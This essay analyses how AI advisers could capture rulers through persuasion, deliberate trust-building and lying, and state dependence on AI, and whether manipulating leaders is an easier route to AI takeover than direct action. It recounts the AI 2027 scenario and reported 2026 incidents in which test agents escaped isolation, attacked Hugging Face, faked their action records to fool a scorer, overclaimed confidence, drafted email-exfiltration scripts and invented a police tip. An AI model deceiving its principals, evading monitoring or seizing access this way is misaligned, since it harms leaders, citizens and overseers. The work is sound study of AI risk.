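These effects fade, but that protects a ruler mainly when he decides slowly. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, about two fifths of its effect on people's opinions remained. A ruler who spends a year debating a tax would have time to drift back towards his earlier view, but if he orders an air strike on the afternoon of the conversation, the effect has no time to fade. The experiments did not test months of repeated conversations, so no one knows whether the effect would fade in a ruler who talks to the same adviser every morning.

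## How reliance weakens the ruler's ability to check

A ruler who talks to the same AI adviser every morning may become easier to persuade. Officials who used to write his analysis will also move to other work. After a few years, he may still be free to refuse the AI's advice but have no alternative to it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step can look sensible at the time.

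### From second opinion to only opinion

Suppose a ruler starts by using an AI system to check his analysts' reports. The system is usually right and much faster than they are, so the finance ministry asks why it still pays for so many analysts. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and the American presidency, Rozenshtein (2025) says that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses video, now do work that once took 2,000. The figure covers one kind of work and doesn't show that the Pentagon dismissed anyone. But a government that dismissed the other 1,980 would lose most of the people who could tell when the software was wrong.

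The analysts who stay get less practice. Someone who used to write 50 assessments a year from raw reports may now write five and approve 45 drafted by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the decline can begin even before the AI is good enough to take over, through "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon. If bright graduates avoid intelligence work for this reason, the service will have fewer good analysts and more reason to automate.

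Losing skill also changes which advice it is rational to accept. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can do a task herself, successfully but at a cost e, or hand it to an AI agent for a smaller fee c. If success is worth r, she should hand it over whenever the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose a sound assessment is worth 100 to the ruler, and that an assessment costs him 10 from the AI system or 30 from his own analysts, who are always right. He should use the system only if it is right more than 80 percent of the time. If his analysts lose practice and their work comes to cost 60, the threshold drops to 50 percent. If they also become wrong one time in ten, it drops to 40 percent. He should then use a system that is right 45 percent of the time, even though he should have rejected it when his analysts were in practice.

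These numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose skills but don't measure how fast. *Looks Fine to Me* found through interviews that some people who used AI agents had become less careful without noticing. But a careless expert can recover much faster than a government can train a new one. Whoever caught the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship had presumably learned to read intelligence before a chatbot could do it for them.

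A government can keep all its agencies and still lose the benefit of having several. Suppose three agencies each have an even chance of spotting a false claim. If they work separately, all three miss it one time in eight. If they start from the same AI draft and always overlook the same things, all three miss it half the time. The ruler receives three reports in both cases, but when the agencies make the same mistakes together, known as correlated errors, their agreement proves little. Kulveit and colleagues add that reviewing an AI system's decisions may itself require more AI.

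Rivalry between states is another reason to hurry. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence or economic planning to fear falling behind states that don't. Rozenshtein imagines one possible result, in which a foreign AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. The military's own AI detects the intrusion within milliseconds, decides that blocking it isn't enough, and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president learns of it at breakfast.

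Few of a ruler's decisions need to be made as quickly as those in air defence. A law on nurseries can wait a month, and a rival who decides faster may gain nothing except making mistakes sooner. Competition therefore explains why states automate air defence, but it is a poor explanation for automating cabinet meetings.

Rejecting the AI's recommendations also becomes harder. A ruler who doubts one can ask a well-staffed ministry for its own analysis within a week. If the ministry has to rebuild its team first, the analysis might take three months, which is useful only if the decision can wait. Trump faced a version of this problem when he ordered agencies to stop using Claude while the Pentagon still depended on it.

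### Trust that an adviser builds in order to use it

A ruler who can no longer check his adviser can still look at how often it was right, but an adviser with other aims can also build a good record. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives he doesn't know. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and one with other aims can sometimes gain by using that credibility to deceive. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarizes this line of work as showing that a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

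A disloyal adviser's best time to lie depends on how much it would gain. Suppose it gains 1 from a routine lie and 200 from a lie that starts a war, and the ruler discovers any lie afterwards and removes the adviser. Each month there is a 1 percent chance that the question of war comes up, and a 1 percent chance that the ruler replaces the adviser for some unrelated reason. War is as likely to come first as replacement, so keeping the ruler's trust is worth half of 200. The adviser therefore does best to tell the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than 100. On average, the ruler will get about four years of honest advice before either event happens.

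Those four years tell him very little about its loyalty. Say he starts out 90 percent sure that the adviser is loyal, and that a loyal adviser always answers routine questions correctly. If a disloyal one does too, both would produce the same record, and a thousand correct answers leave him exactly 90 percent sure. If a disloyal adviser makes a detectable error in 1 percent of its answers, a hundred clean answers raise his confidence to

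0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.96.

A thousand clean answers would practically settle whether the adviser is loyal, but only because this disloyal adviser is careless. Honest mistakes weaken the evidence further. If a loyal adviser also gets 0.5 percent of its answers wrong, a hundred clean answers raise the ruler's confidence in its loyalty to only about 94 percent.

Even if an AI system is honest, a thousand correct answers to routine questions are weak evidence of how it would handle a question of war if its training included nothing similar.

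*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a rule that a sender could follow to repeatedly build trust and exploit it. The sender is truthful until trust reaches an upper threshold, then deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then starts rebuilding. If the thresholds are 60 and 90 percent, for example, a ruler who trusts the sender at 75 percent can't tell from that level alone whether it is in the truthful phase or the deceptive one.

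The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested was much less patient. In their game, the agent earns its fee whenever the user hands over a task, even if it then fails the task. The researchers told the model its true chance of success each time, so any gap between that chance and the confidence it reported came from the incentives. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In their theory, honest reporting can't last, because a user who assumes the agent is honest will blame a failure on bad luck, so bluffing doesn't hurt the agent's reputation.

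Because the model exaggerated, the user lost 68 percent of what they could have gained from delegating. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which the user could not have recovered by being more suspicious. This model is still less dangerous than Sobel's adviser, because it overclaims on ordinary tasks, where the user sees it fail. The researchers also found that it underestimated how secure its reputation would be later, and an adviser has to value its future reputation to hold back from deceiving the user for years.

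In one of the war games in Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2's behavior looks more like patience. It acted with more restraint than it had announced for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn before a deadline. Payne reads this as the model exploiting its reputation. But the deadline alone could explain it, since a model can change course on the last turn without having planned to during the previous 18. GPT-5.2 was also playing a rival leader, who gains nothing by being useful to the other side.

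The order in which decisions arrive also matters. Atakan et al. (2020) point out that either the adviser or the person advised may control it, as when a financial adviser chooses which investments to show a client first. A ruler who decides what to ask can test a new AI adviser on an important, checkable question before he depends on its advice. If the adviser decides which decisions the ruler sees, it can keep him busy with small matters on which it is always right.

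Constant suspicion can also deprive a ruler of good advice. Morris finds that watching an adviser's reputation makes a bad adviser behave better and helps the decision maker find out which kind he has, but it can also silence a good one. Suppose the ruler worries that some advisers always want war. Loyal advisers who detect a real threat know that raising the alarm will make them look like warmongers, and in Morris's model their reputation suffers even if the threat turns out to be real. If they care enough about being heard next time, they will advise calm now. A developer anxious to keep a government contract might train the same caution into its model.

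### How a state could give up judgment by small steps

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their states even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a system that seeks power. Politicians would formally make the decisions but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Eventually, important decisions could no longer reflect what citizens or the politicians themselves want.

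*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar decline, mostly in the economy and the armed forces. It happens through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The paper compares the resulting dependence on AI to dependence on a power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous disruption. By then people have also lost the skills they would need to take over again.

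Both papers offer arguments about what could happen, and no state has yet gone through the whole process. The economic version of the argument relies on competition, since a firm that keeps its slow human managers may go bankrupt. States fail less easily than firms, and a country with a slow cabinet will usually still exist in ten years, which gives its ruler more time to notice a mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that governments, markets and culture keep one another in check. They reply that one can also distort the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. This shows that the checks can fail, but people eventually turned against tobacco, and the example doesn't show that the checks would fail everywhere at once.

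A larger difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about citizens. States have had to treat people tolerably well because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could end that need. A ruler may gain from this, since they note that AI systems don't take bribes, build power bases of their own or defy orders on principle, as long as someone controls them successfully. If it turns out that no one does, the officials who might have warned the ruler or refused to go along will already have left.

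Growing reliance on AI is hard to stop, since people can see where it leads and still recommend the next step. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, warn about dependence in their strategy but also say it is "increasingly essential" to integrate AI into military command, though carefully.

### A slow bureaucracy is also a source of information

American presidents have long complained that the government ignores them. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. About three million civilian employees make decisions that no president can keep track of, and some of them delay or quietly resist the president's orders.

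Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle within a few years. Staff would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check whether memos and agendas across the government agree with his priorities. A president can think seriously about perhaps 20 or 30 issues. The model would infer his "opinion" on everything else, including wetland permits and organic food labels. To keep it accurate, aides would occasionally show him a few of its decisions and ask whether he agreed.

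There has been one crude attempt at something like this. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees, asking them to accept new conditions or resign. Its Department of Government Efficiency later emailed them to ask for a list of what they had done that week. According to Rozenshtein, the department used AI to sort the replies to the first email and to judge from the replies to the second whose work was essential. He later called the effort "abortive" and said he didn't know how far it had got. The episode combined staff cuts with AI, but it doesn't show that AI replaced anyone who used to inform the president.

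The damage to a president's information could be serious, because officials who resist an order often have a reason, which may be a fact he doesn't know. Suppose he wants cheaper bread and believes that a tariff will lower the price. A trade official with the import figures writes a memo explaining that the tariff will raise it. A model trained on the president's speeches would flag the memo as contrary to his priorities, even though it is the advice that would best serve them. Rozenshtein asks whether friction and expert dissent might be "a feature, not a bug", meaning that they protect the public from tyranny. They also protect the president from his own false beliefs.

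In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith raises a related objection by asking what would happen to the new facts that emerge when agencies argue with one another. Rozenshtein answers that whether governments need such deliberation is an empirical question, and that people have often been wrong about what AI can't do. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because even a brilliant model needs somebody to collect the facts, and an agency that can no longer influence a decision has less reason to collect them.

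Goldsmith also doubts that a model could learn what Trump wants. Trump said that he wouldn't have wanted a second strike on an alleged drug boat in September 2025. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it if he expected no trouble. If that guess is right, a model that learned from Trump's public statements would have got his wishes wrong.

Rozenshtein replies that the system only needs to match the president's wishes more closely than the officials it replaces, and he expects it to be most useful for minor decisions that nobody near the president follows. He concedes that the government probably can't build a complete version soon. Goldsmith suggests that a sensible president might prefer several systems, some trained on the judgement of ministers he trusts. That would preserve some disagreement, as long as the ministers' systems also used different sources.

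### Why a ruler might recover

Rulers have often got rid of advisers who seemed indispensable. Otto von Bismarck had run Prussia's government for most of 28 years when Emperor Wilhelm II forced him out in 1890. One of their last quarrels was over an old order that required ministers to consult Bismarck before reporting to the monarch. Wilhelm wanted to hear from them directly.

An AI adviser should be easier to remove than Bismarck was. Unlike Sejanus, it has no guards or allies at court. If a ruler suspects it, he can cancel the contract, and the developer's rivals will be eager to supply a replacement.

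Regular replacement would also disrupt an adviser that was waiting for a big decision. In the example of the disloyal adviser, suppose the monthly chance of replacement rises from 1 to 9 percent. The question of war then comes up before the adviser is replaced only one time in ten, so keeping the ruler's trust is worth 20 to the adviser instead of 100. The adviser will start to lie about smaller matters, where the lies do less harm and can expose it. Replacement helps only if the new system doesn't share the old one's aims. A new version from the same developer might share them, and even a competitor's system would read the same documents, chosen by the same officials.

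Agencies will also fight to keep the ruler's attention, because their budgets and their chiefs' careers depend on it. An intelligence chief who fears that software will replace him has good reason to look for its mistakes and report them to the ruler. Civil servants frustrated Truman's successors, and they could also obstruct a plan to do without them. Their resistance makes a complete loss of rival informants unlikely in a large government, at least for some years. Resistance will be weakest in agencies that already use the same system to write their own reports, because exposing its errors would draw attention to their own.

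## Is manipulating leaders an easier route to AI takeover?

A ruler who can still dismiss his AI adviser can recover from capture, but nobody could recover from an AI takeover. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain so much power over a country, or over the world, that people can never take it back. Losing control of an AI system is less drastic, because people might lose control for a week and then manage to switch the system off. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in September 2026 as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

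An AI system could try to take over by getting a ruler to give the orders it needs. Or it could act directly, by breaking into computers, using force or copying itself to machines that people can't find or shut down. Harari calls takeover through algorithms that leaders trust "far, far more likely" than a robot rebellion. He may be right about robots, but AI agents broke into the systems of several real companies in 2026, while nobody has shown that an AI has gained control of a ruler.

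### The case for going through a ruler

Armies, police forces and tax offices already obey a country's leader. An AI system that tried to take power directly would have to build its own versions of these, steal their equipment or manage without them. If it steered the leader instead, it could use all of them, and the people carrying out the orders would not have to know that the orders originated with an AI.

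Harari thinks dictatorships are especially vulnerable to takeover by an AI that manipulates their ruler. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, but that such rulers were always in danger of being overthrown or turned into puppets by their own subordinates. An autocrat who gives AI systems too much power could become their puppet in the same way. Harari says that to take control of such a regime, an AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". He expects democracies to put up more resistance.

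An AI adviser also doesn't need to break in, because the government pays for it, connects it to government records and trains officials to use it. A ministry would give it files on the first day that a hacker might spend weeks trying to reach.

Steering a ruler can also be legal. An adviser doesn't break the law by listing one option above another or leaving out a doubt. Security software looks for signs such as stolen passwords and strange network traffic, which a slanted memo doesn't produce.

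*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this might happen. It is a fictional scenario informed by forecasts, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of its two endings, an American company builds Agent-5, a system that surpasses the best human experts and secretly serves its misaligned predecessor. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it, and nearly everyone with access uses it for hours every day. It plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, and it trades favours between politicians. It could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

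In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments give their AIs control over enormous weapons programmes and robot factories. The next year the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the AIs' goals, not those of either country. It uses force only in 2030, when robots do nearly all the work it needs and people are in its way.

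*AI 2027* depicts ordinary lobbying and does not assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a little misleading, because no typical lobbyist gets hours a day with most of the cabinet. The story still depends on Agent-5 being far better than any person at the rest of its work, which is how it gets that access.

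### Getting a ruler to keep cooperating

A paranoid ruler may be easy to frighten but hard to steer in one direction for long. He might believe the AI's warning about a treacherous minister one day and suspect the AI itself the next. In 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated, accurate warnings that Germany was about to invade, which shows that even a well-informed source can't count on a suspicious ruler to act.

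An erratic ruler is a problem for any plan with many steps. If a plan needs ten decisions and the ruler independently follows the AI's advice on each with probability 0.9, the chance that he follows it on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A capable AI could improve these odds by trying again or changing the plan, though each new attempt gives people another chance to notice what it is doing.

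Subordinates can also refuse. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they looked more closely at the intelligence behind it, and they would probably look at least as closely at an order to put weapons under software control or to stop monitoring that software. The adviser would have to recommend only orders that seem reasonable to the people who carry them out, or convince those people as well. In *AI 2027*, senior officers feel uneasy about taking humans out of the loop and agree only because they fear China. By then, most senior officials already trust Agent-5. Even in this scenario, then, persuading one person isn't enough. Manipulating Harari's single paranoid individual would be enough only in a state where officials carry out any order or take advice from the same system as the ruler.

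Governments have always had biased advisers. Generals tend to stress threats that would justify a larger army, and scientists tend to stress the dangers they study. Leaders sometimes trust such people too much, and democracies have so far survived it. An AI adviser could be harder to cope with because the same system might summarise the leader's documents, answer his chief of staff's questions and help a think tank write the report he reads at the weekend, leaving him few independent sources of information. This difference matters most if one system dominates. If the chief of staff and the think tank use other systems that don't share its aims, the leader's position is closer to that of a president with a biased general.

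Foreign governments and rival AI systems would be watching too. In *AI 2027*, only China's AI really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. That deal is one of the scenario's boldest assumptions, because the two systems have different goals and each would have to rely on the other to keep the secret for years. China's AI might gain more by warning Beijing and helping it discredit the American system.

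### Fifty rulers

An AI takeover might seem likely even if most rulers resist, because advisers will have many rulers to try. Suppose 50 rulers rely on AI advisers, and each adviser has a 2 percent chance of capturing its ruler. If the 50 outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one adviser succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The 2 percent is invented, but the calculation shows how a small risk to each ruler can add up to a large risk that at least one falls.

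The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, however, because many governments will buy the same few models. Suppose all 50 rulers use one model, which has a 2 percent chance of being misaligned in a way that leads it to capture everyone it advises. There is then a 2 percent chance that all 50 are captured, and otherwise none are. With five such models, each advising ten rulers, the chance of any capture is about 10 percent, and any capture would include at least ten rulers. The average number of captured rulers is one in every case. Sharing models makes capture less likely but much more dangerous, because a takeover would be far easier with many governments than with one.

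The outcomes would also affect each other. If one government caught its AI adviser manipulating it and announced this, the other 49 would have a strong reason to test theirs.

The captured ruler must also lead a state powerful enough to make a takeover possible. Suppose only four of the 50 do. If each has an independent 2 percent risk of being captured, the probability that at least one of the four is captured is about 8 percent. If powerful states protect themselves better and the risk is 0.5 percent each, the probability falls to about 2 percent.

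Influence also has to last. If the plan takes five years, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that the ruler loses office, changes advisers or discovers the manipulation, only about a third of captures will last long enough. Counting only those captures lowers the original 64 percent to 28 percent.

A weak state could still be useful to an AI system that needed somewhere to run. Its ruler could offer data centres, electricity and legal protection from foreign investigators. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies' main worry about a rogue AI is that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. But a weak state can't stop a stronger one from cutting off its supply of chips or attacking its data centres. Its protection would last only while stronger governments didn't know about the AI or didn't care enough to act.

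### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Its agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to get online and send each other messages. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examined the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the board accumulated more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

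Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Some of the test's problems may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains, however, that OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

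Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and staff used other AI tools to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. It closed the gaps, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

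OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised what its agents had done when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

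Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents began leaving each other messages during training in May. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the damage and let the tests resume.

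After the attack, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and locked researchers out of it. The company also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, isolated its test systems more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring what its agents write as they reason.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the episode a "significant loss of control". It fits the UN panel's definition, since for some days nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining the agents. It was still far from a takeover, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout and the company could stop them once it understood what they were doing.

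This makes direct action look fast but hard to sustain. The agents broke into a well-known technology company within days of setting up their message board, and lost everything they had gained soon after people noticed. But investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of their own actions, mostly in small tests that were easy to spot. Agents that tried harder to deceive OpenAI's staff might have lasted much longer.

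The agents' teamwork is also evidence about whether rival AI advisers would expose one another. Agents that were meant to be isolated helped each other even when they gained nothing, and several ended their own runs early to collect information for the others. This is discouraging for a ruler who asks one copy of a model to check another. It is much weaker evidence about models from rival companies or countries, because one internal OpenAI model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity. The agents also did not always cooperate, and one complained on the message board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

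Smaller incidents followed. In October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after another company had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours.

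These cases are poor evidence of how often AI systems manipulate leaders compared with how often they attack computers, because break-ins are easier to discover. A break-in leaves records that its victim has a reason to examine. Hugging Face could study 17,000 recorded events, but nobody outside the Oval Office can read Trump's conversation with Grok.

People are also more alert to direct attacks than to slanted advice. When Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase all had technical failures in November 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a technology contact of his believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence of malicious AI. No one would start an investigation because a memo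 had recommended a blockade ahead of talks. In *AI 2027*, AI masters hacking early. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, welcomes this because it would force governments to face hard security questions before AI can do worse things. Slanted advice would not force them to face those questions.

### How direct action and influence could work together

Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the simpler cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her account, the next step is for agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be able to do this within about six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models over to their side. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company. By then, governments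 and armies might depend completely on its systems, and the agents could use that dependence to seize power.

This sequence begins with hacking and later relies on trust, and its later steps are much more speculative than its first. One reader of Cotra's post listed ways AI might take over, from robots to superhuman persuasion, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another pointed out that she had predicted only the hidden operation for that period. "More than half the way" suggests that the remaining distance can be measured, but nobody knows how hard the later steps are. Escaping from a test is a problem in computer security, while controlling an army for years would also require people to keep supplying and obeying the AI system.

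Hacking could help an AI adviser at an earlier stage, by showing it what a ruler thinks and whom he trusts. Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them. An adviser that received copies of email from a president's office would learn which of its recommendations he had privately doubted and who had encouraged those doubts.

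Agents could also put false information into the sources a ruler uses to check his adviser. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in July an Anthropic model invented an anonymous tip about a homicide and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. Nothing suggests the model was trying to influence any leader. But if an AI adviser warned a ruler of a plot, and an agent working with it sent the same story to his intelligence service, he would take the service's report as independent confirmation.

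Hacking can get an AI system data and some computing power, but not a power station. A ruler whom the system influences can order one built, pay for robot factories, exempt them from inspection and tell the regulator to leave the developer alone. In *AI 2027*, the AI eventually takes over by force, using machines that governments let it build because they trusted its advice.

Break-ins can also undermine an AI system's efforts to manipulate leaders. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its internal model, no government was going to take advice from that model. An AI system that relies on a leader's trust would therefore have a reason to avoid traceable break-ins, as Agent-5 mostly does. Agents acting on their own could still spoil a more patient system's plan by frightening governments into stricter controls.

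### When each is easier

Neither manipulating leaders nor acting directly looks capable of achieving a takeover with the systems of 2026. Direct action can do more immediate damage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a lasting network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even in such a catastrophe, governments would still command their armies and could start disconnecting machines. An AI adviser can already influence single decisions, since chatbots change many people's minds within minutes. Steering a ruler for years is much harder, because current models often answer the same question differently when asked again.

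Manipulating leaders has the greatest advantage over open force if AI systems become able to carry out plans over several years while still depending on people for electricity, chips and repairs. People could cut off those supplies if an AI used force, but an AI they trusted as an adviser could keep receiving them and ask for more. If AI systems remain dependent for only a few months after becoming this capable, though, the adviser may not have time to win much trust.

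Once AI systems could supply and defend themselves, they would no longer need a ruler's orders, and acting directly would become easier than manipulating a ruler. They might reach that point only because rulers had helped them, as in *AI 2027*. Harari's contrast between a puppet ruler and a robot rebellion leaves out the possibility that a puppet ruler pays for the robots that later rebel.

Whether manipulating leaders is easier than direct action depends largely on what people monitor. Direct action would be easier if the AI company had careless security and the government thoroughly checked the advice it received, and manipulation would be easier in the reverse case. Governments seem more likely to end up with strong security and unchecked advice, because break-ins embarrass them and slanted memos usually don't. Running an AI system on a government's own guarded computers, with no internet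 connection, would make it very hard for the system to copy itself or attack anyone, but wouldn't make its advice less slanted.

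## Do a free press and opposition protect democratic leaders?

Harari thinks a manipulative AI would have much more trouble taking over a democracy than a dictatorship. In the Spotmedia interview, he says an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, big companies and campaign groups. Most of these would act only after the president had decided. They might keep the AI from gaining power through him, but he would still have given the orders it manipulated him into giving.

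Reporters and political opponents can tell a democratic leader what his adviser left out, or expose an adviser that has misled him. Legislators, judges and voters can block his orders or replace him. New information can improve a decision if it arrives before he makes it, but blocking or replacing him only limits the damage from a bad one.

### What newspapers do in a famine

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A government that faces a free press and elections has a strong reason to prevent mass starvation, and the press helps it find out where hunger is spreading. China's government faced neither during the Great Leap Forward. Sen reports that at the height of the famine it believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. He points out that Mao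 was praising democracy only as a source of information when he told party officials in 1962 that without it "you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested a related idea using data from 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation per person distributed about 1 percent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. Newspapers in local languages, which tend to cover local events, accounted for most of the difference.

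This is good evidence that newspapers make governments respond, but it doesn't show that they inform leaders. In Besley and Burgess's model, newspapers inform voters. A chief minister may have already known about the failed harvest and sent food because voters were going to read about it.

Sen also found that democracy did much less about ordinary undernourishment in India, which kills people slowly and seldom makes news. An AI adviser that slants a hundred memos slightly would be similarly hard to report on, because no single memo would be newsworthy and the result would not be visible.

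### Why some dictators allow newspapers

Dictators can get some of the same information. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argue that a dictator needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs, and that a fairly free press is a good way to find out. But citizens read it too, and may turn against him. A dictator who lives on oil money can afford incompetent officials, so he gains less from the press and should censor it more. The data fit this argument, since media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones, even after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between countries.

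An AI adviser could change this trade-off. If it can detect a corrupt governor from online complaints and satellite images, the dictator has less reason to tolerate newspapers. He may then close them and lose a source he could have used to check the AI. The model doesn't cover this case, but the conclusion follows from the same reasoning.

A dictator can also have reporters write for him alone. China's state news agency, Xinhua, has long produced confidential reports for officials on subjects it keeps out of the newspapers. Leaders can learn a good deal from these reports, but the reporters have bosses and careers to worry about, and no rival paper will print what they leave out.

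### Who raises the alarm?

Legislators rarely inspect the government's work systematically. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared such inspections to police patrols and argued that Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarms". Congress gives citizens, journalists and interest groups ways to find out what agencies are doing and to complain, and it investigates when they complain. This takes less effort than patrolling, and legislators spend less time on agencies that have done nothing wrong.

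Fire alarms work well when the people harmed know they have been harmed. A farmer who doesn't get drought relief can call his representative. But if an AI adviser leaves an offer of talks out of a president's memo, the diplomats who passed on the offer will probably assume that he read it and said no. To catch the omission, someone would have to compare the memo with the files behind it, which is a job for a patrol. Outsiders can raise the alarm about AI advice only if they find out what the advice was, and two cases from October 2026 show how much their ability to find out varies.

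### Gemini against Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, himself published advice he had received from an AI. He had invited the heads of two investigative bodies, the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to attend cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that these bodies might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The day after the agency's chief attended a meeting, Lee posted an AI answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president.

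Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* reports that Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini warned that it could. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, also from the party, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Others asked about Lee's suspended corruption trials, and the party's leader said Gemini had told him they should of course resume.

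Lee replied that he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts, not because he lacked the answer. His spokesman denied that he had asked it how to govern. The timing partly supports them. Lee had wanted the chiefs to attend since January, so Gemini's answer in October can't have given him the idea. But even before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

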